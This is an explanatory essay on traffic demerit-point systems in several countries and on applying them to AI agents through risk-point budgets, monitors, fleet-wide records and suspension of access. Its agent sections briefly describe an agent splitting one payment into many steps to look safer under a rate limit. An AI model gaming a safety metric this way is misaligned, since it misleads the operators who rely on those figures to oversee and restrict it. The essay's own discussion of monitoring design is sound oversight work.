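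Only offences per kilometre describes how people drive, and even that can rise when driving doesn't change, since a lower speed limit turns some previously legal driving into speeding. More driving leads to more crashes in total but doesn't make each kilometre riskier. The other three factors can grow without any increase in danger.

The factors also affect each other. In 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, attributed a noticeable rise in traffic cases mainly to more precise detection equipment. The extra cases take longer to process, so the Bundesrat proposed giving the authorities nine months instead of three to pursue an offence. Without more time or staff, better detection can lower the share of cases that end in a conviction.

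### Quebec's growth after 2000

Chandler reports that recorded violations in Quebec between 1998 and 2010 were lowest in 2000, at 563,964, and highest in 2007, at 1,035,031, an increase of 84 per cent. Licence revocations rose from 11,107 in 2000 to 29,985 in 2009, or 2.7 times as many. These figures may exaggerate the long-term trend because they compare the lowest and highest years, and Chandler does not report the years in between.

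The figures cannot show how much of the growth came from worse driving. Quebecers may have driven more or broken the rules more often, the police may have written more tickets, or the courts may have convicted more of the people who contested them. Chandler has no data on kilometres driven or on policing. A stricter tariff cannot explain the growth in violations, because each violation counts once, however many points it carries, but it could have contributed to the revocations. Some revocations may have had nothing to do with points, since drivers can also lose their licences for Criminal Code convictions.

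Revocations can grow much faster than violations even if no new group of dangerous drivers appears. Under the earlier assumption that convictions occur independently, a driver with two a year has a 21 per cent chance of reaching six within two years. If that driver's rate rises by 84 per cent, the chance rises about three and a half times, to 74 per cent. For a driver with one conviction a year, the same percentage rise makes the chance ten times as high. The effect would be the same whether the increase came from more traffic, more policing or worse driving.

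An authority can offset such growth by raising the threshold. Quebec raised its threshold from 12 points to 15 in January 1990, long before the growth that Chandler records. At the average of 2.4 points per conviction, a driver then needed about six convictions to reach the limit instead of five. For a driver with two convictions a year, the chance of reaching it within two years fell from 37 to 21 per cent. An increase of about 23 per cent in convictions would bring that chance back to 37 per cent.

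### Singapore's cameras, tariff and threshold

Singapore publishes accident figures alongside its violation counts, which helps distinguish worse driving from better detection. The figures below come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Road Traffic Situation 2026* (2026) and include only accidents that injured or killed someone.

| First half of | Speeding violations detected | Speed-related accidents | Red-light violations detected | Red-light accidents |
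|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 81,141 | 269 | 17,508 | 47 |
| 2025 | 119,640 | 457 | 13,832 | 106 |
| 2026 | 126,976 | 437 | 9,454 | 102 |

In the first year, detected speeding rose by 47 per cent and speed-related accidents by 70 per cent, so much of the growth in violations may have been real. In the second year, detections rose by another 6 per cent while accidents fell by 4 per cent. The police suggest the latest increase may reflect more enforcement operations and more red-light cameras being used to catch speeding, in which case the increase would be point inflation.

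Violation counts can also give false comfort. Over the two years, detected red-light violations fell by almost half while red-light accidents more than doubled.

Singapore has also raised the number of points for each speeding offence. The Straits Times' *More demerit points, higher fines for speeding offences from Jan 1, 2026* reports that driving up to 20 km/h over the limit now carries 6 points instead of 4, and 41 to 50 km/h over carries 18 instead of 12. If the mix of offences like these stayed the same, the higher points per offence and the extra detections would together produce 59 per cent more points than a year earlier.

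The threshold will change in the same direction. From 1 January 2027, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Tightening Of The Driver Improvement Points System (DIPS)* (2026), experienced drivers will face a first suspension at 18 points within 24 months, down from 24 points. The table shows how many offences of one kind lead to that suspension.

| Speed over the limit | Until the end of 2025 | In 2026 | From 2027 |
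|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 km/h | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 41–50 km/h | 2 | 2 | 1 |

One reason the police gave was that road deaths rose from 142 in 2024 to 149 in 2025, the highest number in ten years. They want to deter violations and keep offenders off the road for longer. A first suspension will therefore last four months instead of 12 weeks, and AsiaOne's *From 24 to 18* (2026) reports that a fourth or later suspension will last five years.

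Offences that carried 24 points will carry 18, because a single offence will still be enough for a suspension. As a result, driving 45 km/h over the limit will carry as many points as driving 80 km/h over it, though the courts can still treat the two differently.

On the day of the change, Singapore's police will also deduct up to six points from each experienced driver's existing record. A driver with 20 points, four short of the old limit, will then have 14, four short of the new one. Unions had worried about people who drive for a living, and NTUC's *Platform Work Associations and National Transport Workers’ Union Support Intent* (2026) credits their feedback for the deduction.

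The deduction fully offsets the change only for drivers with at least six points, although the police say it ensures that no driver ends up closer to the limit. A driver with no points goes from 24 points below the limit to 18. Any unused deduction covers only offences committed before 2027.

The effect of the new threshold will be hard to measure. Road deaths had already fallen from 79 in the first half of 2025 to 61 in the first half of 2026, before it took effect. A fall is also likely after an unusually bad year, whatever the authorities do. The new tariff and the extra cameras arrived at almost the same time, so a simple comparison of 2025 with 2027 would mix these effects.

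### Germany's smaller scale

On 1 May 2014, Germany lowered the total at which drivers lose their licence from 18 points to 8. Offences had carried one to seven points and now carry one to three, so the reform was closer to a change of scale than to a stricter limit, though it looks harsher than Singapore's change.

The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (Bundesregierung, 2013), describes the old rules as complicated and hard to follow. It argues that drivers would accept simpler rules more readily, which would help road safety. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, then in opposition, replied in *Punktereform* (2013) that the new system would be no simpler or clearer.

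The Bundesregierung's later *Bericht über die Evaluation der Fahreignungsseminare* (2019) gives a further reason for the coarser scale. It cites research by Schade that a driver's risk depends on the number of offences, not the number of points, which agrees with the Californian evidence. Germany also stopped recording offences that have little to do with safety. The trade association BGA gives the example of driving in a low-emission zone without permission, entries for which disappeared from the records on the day of the reform.

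The government converted existing totals so that every driver stayed at the same stage of the system. BGA's conversion table turns 16 or 17 old points into 7 new ones, just short of the limit, and 8 to 10 old points into 4, the level for a first warning. According to the bill, drivers already on the register would spend an estimated 9.5 million hours in total adjusting to the change.

The next table shows how many drivers reached each stage in a year. The figures are rounded, and those for 2013 are estimates from a sample.

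| Year | First warning | Second stage | Licence withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (old scale) | 163,000 | 22,000 | 4,000 |
| 2015 | 160,000 | 44,000 | 4,000 |
| 2016 | 161,000 | 31,000 | 4,200 |
| 2017 | 196,000 | 37,000 | 4,000 |

Licence withdrawals hardly changed, much as the government had forecast (a rise from 5,000 to 5,100). It had also expected many more drivers to reach the second stage. The official evaluation tested the course introduced with the reform, not the new scale, so it does not show whether the scale made roads safer.

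A less conspicuous part of the reform had a larger effect on the register. Germany began keeping minor offences on the register for two and a half years instead of two, and abolished a rule under which a new offence could postpone the expiry of older ones. The number of people on the register hardly changed at first, then rose from 8.6 million in January 2016 to 10.1 million in January 2017. The German government attributes most of this increase to the longer expiry period. The delay makes sense because no offence recorded under the new rules could be more than two years old until May 2016.

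### New York and Poland change how long points count

New York has kept its threshold at 11 points but now counts points for longer, to reach more drivers. Since 16 February 2026, points count for 24 months from the date of the offence instead of 18, according to the New York City Business Integrity Commission's *New DMV Point System for Drivers’ Licenses* (2026).

*Bad Drivers Will Face Increased Points for Serious Violations*, Carey's article for the motoring club AAA, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expects the longer window to increase the number of "persistent violators" by 40 per cent. The number can rise without any change in how these drivers behave. Newsday describes the 40 per cent as an increase in suspensions or revocations, but persistent violators first go to a hearing and may keep their licences.

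The DMV first proposed the changes in 2023. RiverheadLOCAL's *NY drivers now face steeply increased points for several serious driving offenses* (2026) reports that the DMV aimed to act against "persistently dangerous drivers". The changes raise the points for passing a stopped school bus from 5 to 8, for racing from 0 to 5, and for drink-driving, which the courts already punished with loss of the licence, from 0 to 11. However, the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Administrative action* does not treat a driver as a persistent violator if all 11 points come from a single drink- or drug-driving case.

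Raising the points for one offence can make another more attractive. Streetsblog's *DWI Convictions Will Finally Mean License Points in New York State* notes that a drunk driver who injures someone and flees risks 5 points, while staying for a breath test can lead to 11. Plea bargains may also limit the effect of raising points, because New York's traffic courts often let drivers admit to a lesser offence, and higher points give them more reason to ask.

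Newsday notes that tickets from red-light, speed and bus cameras carry no points in New York, so adding cameras does not inflate drivers' point totals and push more of them over the threshold. The disadvantage is that a driver whom cameras catch every week can keep a clean record.

It is too early to know whether the changes have reduced crashes. Suspensions may prevent less harm than the DMV hopes, since many people drive without a licence. Newsday reports that unlicensed drivers make up 2 per cent of drivers on Long Island but about 14 per cent of those in fatal crashes.

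Poland extended the life of demerit points from one year to two in September 2022, then returned it to one year in September 2023. For a driver who offends at a steady rate, doubling the life of each point eventually doubles the total.

### Double points and returned points in Australia

During holiday periods, New South Wales doubles the demerit points for offences such as speeding and using a phone at the wheel. The same offence can move a driver twice as far toward suspension at Easter as it would a week later. Holiday traffic may make speeding more dangerous, but unless it doubles the danger, some of the extra points are inflation meant to deter drivers.

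The state has also trialled removing one demerit point from drivers who go a year without an offence (Aguas, 2023, *More than a million NSW drivers still eligible for demerit point reduction*). At the start 1.7 million drivers were eligible, and almost 400,000 of them had offended by December 2023, with five weeks of the trial left.

The remaining 1.3 million are weak evidence that the offer worked, because many drivers go a year without an offence anyway and the trial had no comparison group. Road deaths in the state rose by 61, to 337, in the year to mid-December, but that does not prove the trial failed, because more people might have died without it.

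### A total or a rate for agents

For an AI agent, the five factors are the number of actions, violations per action, the share of violations that reviewers or software notice, the share they confirm, and the risk points per violation. If the operator gives the agent more work or installs a better monitor, a fixed risk-point budget will run out sooner even though the agent behaves as before.

Point inflation caused by better monitoring is the easier kind to correct. Unlike a new traffic camera, a new monitor can check past activity, so an operator can run it over last month's log. If it finds 40 real violations where the old monitor found 20, the operator can double the limit and be as strict as before. Without some adjustment, staff who depend on the agent would have a reason to resist better monitoring.

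The old limit should stay in place, however, if the operator chose it believing that there were only 20 violations. In that case the new monitor has shown that the agent does twice as much harm as anyone thought, and the agent should lose some of its freedom.

An agent can also go from a clean record to its limit overnight when an operator checks old logs and finds past violations. Germany's bill dealt with a similar problem by requiring a warning at each stage. A driver who reached eight points without the second-stage warning went back to seven. An operator could do the same for minor violations it discovers late, as long as the agent has stopped committing them.

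Even when an agent is doing more work, a limit on total points makes sense if the aim is to contain harm. Thousands of correct refunds don't help a customer who loses money through a wrong one, and the operator can afford only so many losses. When the total reaches the limit, someone has to decide whether the additional work is worth the additional harm.

The reason to divide points by activity, as the American trucking score divides them by distance, is that the rate shows whether the agent's conduct has changed. If a fixed limit on total points stops a reliable but busy agent every week, the operator may get used to raising the limit and do so even when the agent has become less careful.

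A limit on the rate of harm does not cap total harm, which grows in step with activity when the rate is constant. A rate is also easy to manipulate if it counts every action, because an agent can split one payment into ten harmless steps and appear ten times as safe. Counting completed payments instead would prevent this.

The rate is the better guide to whether an agent should keep its freedom, while a cap on the total across all agents can limit the harm. If the total reaches its cap while the rate is steady, the operator should reconsider the amount of work, since retraining the agent would not address the cause.

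Before changing a tariff, threshold or expiry period, the operator can apply the new rules to old logs and count how many agents would cross the limit, much as New York forecast its 40 per cent. It should also avoid changing several rules at once, or, like Singapore, it will have difficulty working out which change caused the result.

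## Who carries the points when drivers, companies or software offend

A well-chosen threshold does little good if the points go on the wrong record. Drivers sometimes persuade someone else to accept their points, and employers sometimes fail to say who was driving. A driverless car has no driver to give points to.

### Points on someone else's licence

A speed camera photographs a number plate, so the authority has to ask the car's owner who was driving. In 2013 an English court jailed Chris Huhne, a former cabinet minister, and Vicky Pryce, his former wife, for eight months each because she had accepted the points for his speeding ten years earlier. Other drivers pay someone to take their points, and France has made this trade a specific offence. Nobody can count the successful swaps, because the driving records they produce look like any others.

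Transferring even some points to another person makes a threshold much less effective. Under the earlier assumptions, if a driver who averages two convictions a year puts half of them on someone else's record, the chance of reaching six convictions within two years falls from 21 to 1.7 per cent. The problem mostly arises with camera offences, because an officer who stops a car can check the driver's licence.

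When a driver offends in a company car, the fine goes to the company. If the company pays it without naming the driver, nobody gets any points. In the Australian Capital Territory, a company that receives a second "strike" and still doesn't identify the driver gets a warning notice with a deadline, according to Access Canberra's *Corporate infringements*. If it misses the deadline, the authority suspends the vehicle's registration for six months or until the company names the driver. If the company sells the vehicle, the suspension moves to another one it owns.

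South African law gives employers 32 days to name the driver, who then takes both the penalty and the points, as Creamer Media's *AARTO compliance and employment ramifications* (2023) explains. After that, the employer can no longer name the driver. The motor trade body RMI adds that a company's representative cannot take points on behalf of its drivers and must make sure the points go to the right person.

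### Sparing drivers who would suffer most

In Britain, a driver who collects 12 points within three years normally loses their licence for at least six months. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court can shorten or waive the ban if it would cause "exceptional hardship", so some people legally drive with 12 points or more. Drivers cannot rely on the same circumstances again within three years.

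The case for the exemption is that a ban can hurt people who have done nothing wrong, such as the employees of a small firm whose owner visits every customer by car, or a driver's disabled relative in a village without a bus. A fixed threshold does not account for this harm. It also does not adjust for distance driven, so it can catch careful people who drive a lot for work and have more to lose from a ban.

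However, the threat of a ban deters drivers less if they expect a court to make an exception for them. The exemption also applies only to drivers who have reached the limit, and almost all of those in the earlier hypothetical population were high-rate offenders. If a driver averages two convictions a year, a court that waives a six-month ban can expect one more conviction during those months. The court hears about the driver's family and employer, but not from the people the driver may later injure, because nobody knows who they will be.

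Luxembourg refuses exceptions for work driving, while Quebec offers a restricted licence for it. A restricted licence is a good compromise for an office worker who needs to commute, but it does much less to protect the public from a delivery driver, who does most of their driving at work.

### Driving without a licence

Suspension prevents harm only if drivers obey it. The earlier figures for Long Island imply that unlicensed drivers are in fatal crashes at about eight times the rate of licensed ones. The unlicensed group includes people who never had a licence, so the figures do not show how many suspended drivers keep driving or how dangerous they are.

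The effect on a points scheme can still be large. If half of the suspended drivers in the earlier example kept driving as before, the suspensions would prevent about 550 convictions instead of 1,100.

Authorities can act against the vehicle as well as the driver, as Quebec does when someone drives during a revocation. Police can check a number plate without stopping the car, so a registration suspension is easier to enforce than a licence suspension. But relatives or colleagues who share the vehicle also lose the use of it.

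### Company fleets in South Africa

South Africa plans to give points to companies as well as drivers under its Administrative Adjudication of Road Traffic Offences Act (AARTO). According to the Western Cape Government, the points system covers driving licences, professional driving permits, the operator cards that commercial vehicles need, and the licence discs of company-owned vehicles. Drink-driving and reckless driving stay with the criminal courts.

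Transport companies will have a points total for each vehicle and another for the company as a whole. According to Labour Guide's *AARTO Demerit Points Explained*, a vehicle that exceeds its limit loses its operator card for three months, and a company that exceeds its own limit loses the cards for all its vehicles. Labour Guide gives the vehicle limit as 12 points, but the campaign site Dear South Africa puts it at 15 under later rules.

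The company limit has to grow with the fleet. Suppose a company has 100 lorries that each collect one point a year, and each record loses one point every three months. No lorry would build up a balance, but the company would exceed a fleet-wide limit of 15 in about two months. The *Administrative Adjudication of Road Traffic Offences Regulations, 2008* (Government Gazette, 2008) therefore tie the limit to the number of vehicles the company owns.

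When a company sells a vehicle, the points also stay on the company's record and pass to the next vehicle it buys, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa's new driving rules are coming*.

Under the 2008 rules in the Government Gazette, a company outside the transport business received no points but paid three times the normal penalty. Later rules, which Dear South Africa summarises, set a 15-point maximum for such a company's licence disc. Some argue that fines alone do too little to deter the rich, and this change extends that argument to companies.

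None of this is in force yet. *Here's how Aarto's demerit system could affect company fleets and their drivers* (Mabena, 2026) reported in August that the points phase would take effect on 1 September 2026, but it did not. On 29 November, the transport minister, Barbara Creecy, said the second phase was 98 per cent complete (eNCA, *'Change behaviour or lose right to drive'*, 2026). That phase brings electronic notices and stricter penalties to 62 municipal areas. The third phase will add 151 more, and the fourth will introduce points. *RTIA presses ahead with tech-driven AARTO rollout* (Mawson, 2026) gives 2027 as the expected date.

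Demerit points have had many expected start dates. The Western Cape Government expected them to start on 1 July 2022, and allAfrica's *New Demerit System* (2026) gives an expected date of 1 July 2026. SAnews' *Brakes put on Aarto implementation* (2010) quotes an official who expected a delay of "about two or three months" in extending the wider system to four more cities.

In 2010, a pilot in Johannesburg and Pretoria was already having trouble uploading offences to the national register and keeping it current. The register matters because a driver's points are supposed to follow them between municipalities. Mawson reports that the agency in charge has now set up a central database that tracks each offence from the day it happens.

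The 2026 disputes have been about readiness and appeals. SAnews' *Implementation of AARTO continues* (2026) describes an urgent court application by the association of local governments, which was concerned about equipment and funding. The court let the second phase go ahead. The Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse, a campaign group, has asked the courts to halt it because the independent appeals tribunal is not yet running. The agency has promised that the tribunal will be in place before points begin.

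South Africa therefore has a detailed design for company records but no results. Its experience so far mainly shows how much an authority needs in place before it can fairly assign the first point.

### California's notices to driverless car makers

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on 28 April 2026 that let police cite the manufacturer when one of its driverless cars commits a moving violation. Manufacturers need a DMV permit, which they can get only after staged test driving, and violations can put it at risk.

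California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure, which began on 1 July. An officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer may notify the car's remote operator, and either leaves the notice with the registration papers in the car or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends the notice to the manufacturer's address.

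The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's driving seemed to endanger people. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. This penalty matters because, under this procedure, the regulator depends on the company to report its own violations. According to the legal site Inside Global Tech, the DMV can also request information itself, for example about a vehicle's risky behaviour.

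The California DMV's regulations then let it reduce the number of cars on the road each day, exclude certain areas, road types or weather, shorten the hours of operation, or require a test driver or support staff in the car. The April announcement also mentions speed limits. In more serious cases, the DMV can suspend or revoke the permit. How quickly it can act depends on the danger.

| | Ordinary order | Immediate order |
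|---|---|---|
| Example of a reason | Unreasonable risk of injury | Imminent hazard |
| Notice to the manufacturer | 30 days | None |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| When the hearing takes place | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request, with the order in force |

The DMV's director, or an officer the director appoints from the department's staff, conducts the hearing, so the manufacturer's first appeal is to the body that made the order. The DMV lifts a restriction only after the manufacturer submits data on how it has dealt with the problem and the DMV is satisfied with that data.

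The earlier version of *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the California Code of Regulations, let the regulator suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly notes that the robotaxi company Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Milder options may make a regulator more willing to act early, when stopping the whole service would seem excessive.

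California's rules don't set points for each offence, a points total or a threshold, and no other authority appears to give driverless cars demerit points either. The DMV decides how many notices would lead to a restriction. It can therefore treat one dangerous act more seriously than 50 trivial ones, but a manufacturer cannot work out how close it is to a sanction, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the DMV treats companies alike.

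A points threshold set for individual drivers would not work for a company with a large fleet. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the State Assembly. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 750 years to drive that far.

Parking tickets show the same difference in scale. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave the robotaxi company Waymo 8,309 tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with $957,008 in fines. The rate rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026. If each ticket carried one point, Waymo would now reach a 15-point limit every day. The figures don't account for the number of cars or trips, so the rise doesn't show that Waymo's cars park worse than before.

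### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026, barring its driverless cars from every freeway in California. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a video of the Highway 280 incident in which a Waymo tries to pass officers who are slowing traffic.

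The DMV had also imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, when Waymo stopped freeway rides in four cities. In June, a recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July after updating its software, but its cars then drove into a construction zone again. The DMV cited these repeated incursions, not the number of notices, as the reason for the ban.

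Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped driving on freeways outside California while it reviewed its performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a human driver's mistake in California would be no reason to take drivers in Miami off the road.

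Separate records for each car would have hidden this problem, which is visible only in a record for the whole fleet. Three cars out of almost 4,000 would each have had one violation, and none would have been near a limit.

The ban is also narrower than a suspension, because the DMV prohibited only the type of driving in which the fault had appeared. Waymo's cars can still use ordinary streets, where the company says it provides over half a million trips a week. It is too early to say whether the restriction will lead to a lasting fix, and the failure of the May measures is a reason for doubt.

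### Which record an agent's violations belong on

AI agents are more like Waymo's cars than human drivers. An operator may run hundreds of copies of one model, and other operators may use the same model for different work. If each copy has its own record, a fault in the model can cause many violations without bringing any copy near its limit. An operator who replaces a copy would also start again with a clean record. South Africa avoids this problem by carrying a company's points over to its next vehicle.

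A violation can result from the model, the way an operator has set up the agent, or the operator's general supervision. The log entry for each violation should therefore identify the model version, the deployment (the agent's instructions, tools and permissions for a particular job) and the operator. The imaginary figures below show why this helps. They give violations per 10,000 payments for three operators who each use two versions of a model for the same job.

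| Operator | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 14 |

Every operator has six or seven more violations with version 2 than with version 1, so the model is probably at fault and its developer should look into it. Operator C has at least five more violations than the others with either version, which suggests a problem with its instructions or supervision. If operator A used only version 2 and saw only its own records, it could not tell whether the model or its own mistakes caused its 8 violations.

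Someone therefore has to combine records from different operators. The developer could do this, but it has an interest in blaming operators, just as operators have an interest in blaming the model. An independent register would be more trustworthy. Operators may not want to share logs that contain customers' data, but a count of violations and actions for each version would be enough for a comparison like the one in the table. Reports should also go to the register automatically, so that it does not depend on companies to report their own violations.

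One entry with three labels is better than three separate charges, since the violation happened only once. The South African rules of 2008 similarly charge only the offence with the most points when several arise from the same circumstances. Labels also make a common cause easier to recognise. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) describes a record in which a single change could have prevented three-quarters of the tickets.

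South Africa's deadline for naming a driver suggests a workable default for who carries the points until a review finds the cause. The operator, who chose to deploy the agent, could carry them unless it shows from the log within a set time that the fault lies in the model. The restriction should start immediately in either case, because the agent may repeat the violation while the companies dispute who is at fault.

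Operators will also plead hardship. A company whose only payroll system is an agent could argue that suspending it would leave employees unpaid. As with drivers, the people who would suffer did nothing wrong. But the operator can let the work continue while a person approves each payment, an option courts rarely have with drivers. The exemption then covers the task but doesn't let the agent act alone. An operator that plans for this has little reason to ask for a broader exemption.

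Withdrawing an agent's access is a more reliable suspension than a driving ban, but only if the operator has a complete list of the accounts and tools the agent can use.

A points system for software also needs a rule for updates. A new model version may behave so differently that old violations are poor evidence about it, and carrying over every point would discourage developers from fixing faults. But Waymo's return to the freeways shows the risk of assuming that an update has worked. A reasonable rule is to start a new points total for the new version, keep the old history visible, and leave any restriction on the affected task in place until tests show the fault is gone.

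## Probation for new drivers and retraining for repeat offenders

New drivers have no driving record, so the licensing authority cannot tell how they will drive alone. Many authorities therefore put them on probation, an initial period with stricter limits.

One reason is that early offences say more about a driver than later ones. In an earlier example, 30 per cent of drivers were risky, with one conviction every two years on average, and the rest had a tenth as many. In that example, the odds that a driver with k convictions in t years is risky are

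odds = (0.3/0.7) × 10^k × exp(−0.45t)

Each conviction multiplies by ten the odds that a driver is risky, and each year that passes cuts them by about a third. A driver with one conviction in the first year has a 73 per cent chance of being risky. If the only conviction comes in the eleventh year, the chance is 3 per cent.

### Lower limits and staged permissions

Britain revokes a new driver's licence if they reach 6 points, half the usual limit of 12, within two years of passing the test. France gives new drivers 6 points instead of 12 and lets them earn the rest through offence-free years. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño note that the Netherlands and Finland have points schemes only for new drivers.

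Singapore's probation lasts a year. From January 2027 the Singapore Police Force will revoke a new driver's licence at 12 points instead of 13. Running a red light and using a handheld phone each carry 12 points, according to the Singapore website AA Highway, so either offence will be enough by itself. Two minor speeding offences at 6 points each will also be enough, whereas it now takes three.

Under a driving licence directive from the European Union (2025), member states must put new drivers on probation for at least two years. The European Transport Safety Council, in *New EU rules on driving licences*, calls this the first probation to cover the whole EU, but notes that lawmakers dropped a proposed total alcohol ban for new drivers. States must instead set stricter drink-driving rules or penalties for new drivers than for others. The directive sets no points limit. If a state extends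 someone's probation for unlawful conduct, it must record the new period on the licence.

Graduated licensing restricts the riskiest kinds of driving, such as driving at night or with teenage passengers, until the driver has more experience. These limits apply whether or not the driver has committed an offence.

### Britain's six-point limit

Under Britain's New Drivers Act, in force since June 1997, drivers who reach six points go back to a learner's licence until they pass the theory and practical tests again. There is no fixed ban, so some regain their full licence quickly.

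An evaluation by Simpson and colleagues in 2002 found that new drivers' offending in their second year fell significantly after the Act. However, it did not have full two-year records for any driver who passed after the Act began, so it may have missed some second-year offences. *Novice drivers* (Kinnear, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) used more complete records and found no such fall. The share of drivers who offended in their second year was 5.8 to 6.7 per cent among those who passed in 1992–94 and 5.8 to 6.6 per cent among those who passed in 1998–2000.

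The share of new drivers who collected six or more points in their first two years dropped from 3.6 per cent before the Act to between 1.6 and 2.2 per cent after it. Among drivers who had passed five years earlier, whom the Act did not affect, the share stayed between 2.4 and 2.7 per cent. Taking offenders off the road cannot explain the difference, because drivers lose their licences only after reaching six points. Either the threat of losing their licences made new drivers more careful, or courts gave them fewer points so that they could keep their licences.

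Driving without insurance carries at least six points in Britain, so a new driver loses their licence after one offence. These offences fell from 16 to 8 per cent of all offences by new drivers, which is consistent with deterrence. Their share had risen again to 12 per cent by 2008–10, and Kinnear and colleagues suspect that the recession had made insurance unaffordable for some people.

The effect on crashes is much less clear. Fewer drivers aged 17 and 18 were in collisions after the Act, but fewer people of that age held a licence. The number of collisions involving death or serious injury per licensed driver rose by about 30 per cent between 1997 and 1999. Kinnear and colleagues conclude that any safety benefit came mainly from people putting off learning to drive.

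New drivers may not have become more dangerous. The collision figures can include learners and people driving illegally, who do not count as licence holders, so a fall in licences raises the ratio of collisions to licence holders even if licensed drivers are as safe as before. The theory test that Britain had introduced in 1996 may also have delayed some licences. There is therefore good evidence that repeat offending fell under the Act, but not that driving became safer.

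A low limit also catches many ordinary drivers. In the earlier hypothetical population, suppose the limit were two convictions in two years, which is roughly Britain's rule for three-point offences. About 9,100 of the 10,000 high-rate drivers would lose their licences, along with 36,600 of the 990,000 ordinary drivers, who would make up four in five of those losing them. This is a reason to choose a milder sanction, such as a retest instead of a six-month ban.

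Of the 716,583 people who first passed the driving test in 2009, 12,647 had their licences revoked. By the end of 2012, 7,056 of them had passed again, and 769 of those (11 per cent) had reoffended. The rate for all new drivers was 10 per cent over a full two years, but many of those who retook the test had been back on the road for less than two years. Those who retook the test had already passed it before losing their licences, so lack of skill was probably not their main problem.

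A driver who passes the driving test again faces the ordinary 12-point limit, because the Act applies only to a first licence. Kinnear and colleagues see no logical reason for this, and it seems backwards to allow more points to drivers who have just failed probation.

### Practice, age and restricted driving

There is better evidence that graduated licensing reduces crashes. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a 2011 review by Russell and colleagues, covered 34 studies. According to the Public Health Law Research programme, it found a median fall of 15.5 per cent in crash rates among 16-year-olds. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws*, a later study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, found falls of 16 per cent at age 16 and 11 per cent at 17.

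Neither figure shows that individual teenagers drove better. The American meta-analysis often counts crashes per teenager, including those who do not drive, so a law that only delays licences will appear to work. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, notes that those on graduated licensing include no randomised trials.

Delaying solo driving may move some of the risk to a later age. HealthDay (2011) describes a national study led by Scott Masten in which the strongest American laws for new drivers were associated with 26 per cent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but slightly more among 18-year-olds. Many states exempt people who wait until they are 18 from these laws, so some of them may start driving alone with less practice.

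Ohio requires learners under 18 to complete 24 hours of theory lessons, 8 hours with a professional instructor and 50 hours of practice, and to hold a learner's permit for at least six months. Learners aged 18 or over are exempt from all of these requirements. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed people who applied for their first licence in 2018.

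| Age when licensed | Rules for under-18s | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | Yes | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | No | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | No | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | No | 27.2 | 130.5 |

The crash rate peaks among drivers licensed at 18, the age at which the rules stop applying. If age were all that mattered, it should have been highest among those licensed at 16. After adjusting for neighbourhood income, time with a permit and test results, Walshe and colleagues still found 27 per cent fewer crashes in the first two months among drivers licensed at 16 than among those licensed at 18.

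But drivers licensed at 17 had 22 per cent more crashes in the first year than those licensed at 16, although both groups faced the same rules. People who get a licence later evidently differ in other ways, which may also explain part of the peak at 18. The study also has no data on distance driven, and it cannot separate the benefit of lessons from that of the limits on under-18s' driving after the test.

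A randomised trial in DeKalb, Georgia, reported in 1983, tested training more directly. According to Walshe and colleagues, a later analysis found that trained drivers had 13 per cent fewer crashes in the first six months, but the benefit did not last through the following year or two. Trained teenagers also tended to get their licences sooner, which could cancel the gain. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a planned American trial that will randomly assign 999 learners to lessons with an instructor, online hazard training or an unrelated course.

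In Britain, over 28,000 young learners and new drivers joined a study of voluntary measures, according to the Department for Transport's *Driver 2020 evaluation* (2025). TRL's *Driver2020 Summary of Findings* reports that drivers who engaged with hazard training sped less often in their first three months. Those who engaged with a mentoring agreement reported driving less in the dark four to six months after the test. These results are weak evidence of an effect because cautious people may be more likely to engage with such measures.

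Studies of single restrictions give the clearest evidence for passenger limits. NHTSA (2015) reports that a limit of one teenage passenger reduced 16-year-olds' fatal crashes with passengers by 20 per cent. Longer permit periods and night curfews starting at midnight had no reliable effect by themselves. Sixteen-year-olds had 21 per cent fewer crashes under programmes that let drivers advance only with a clean record, but these programmes also contained other restrictions, so the clean-record rule may not have caused the reduction.

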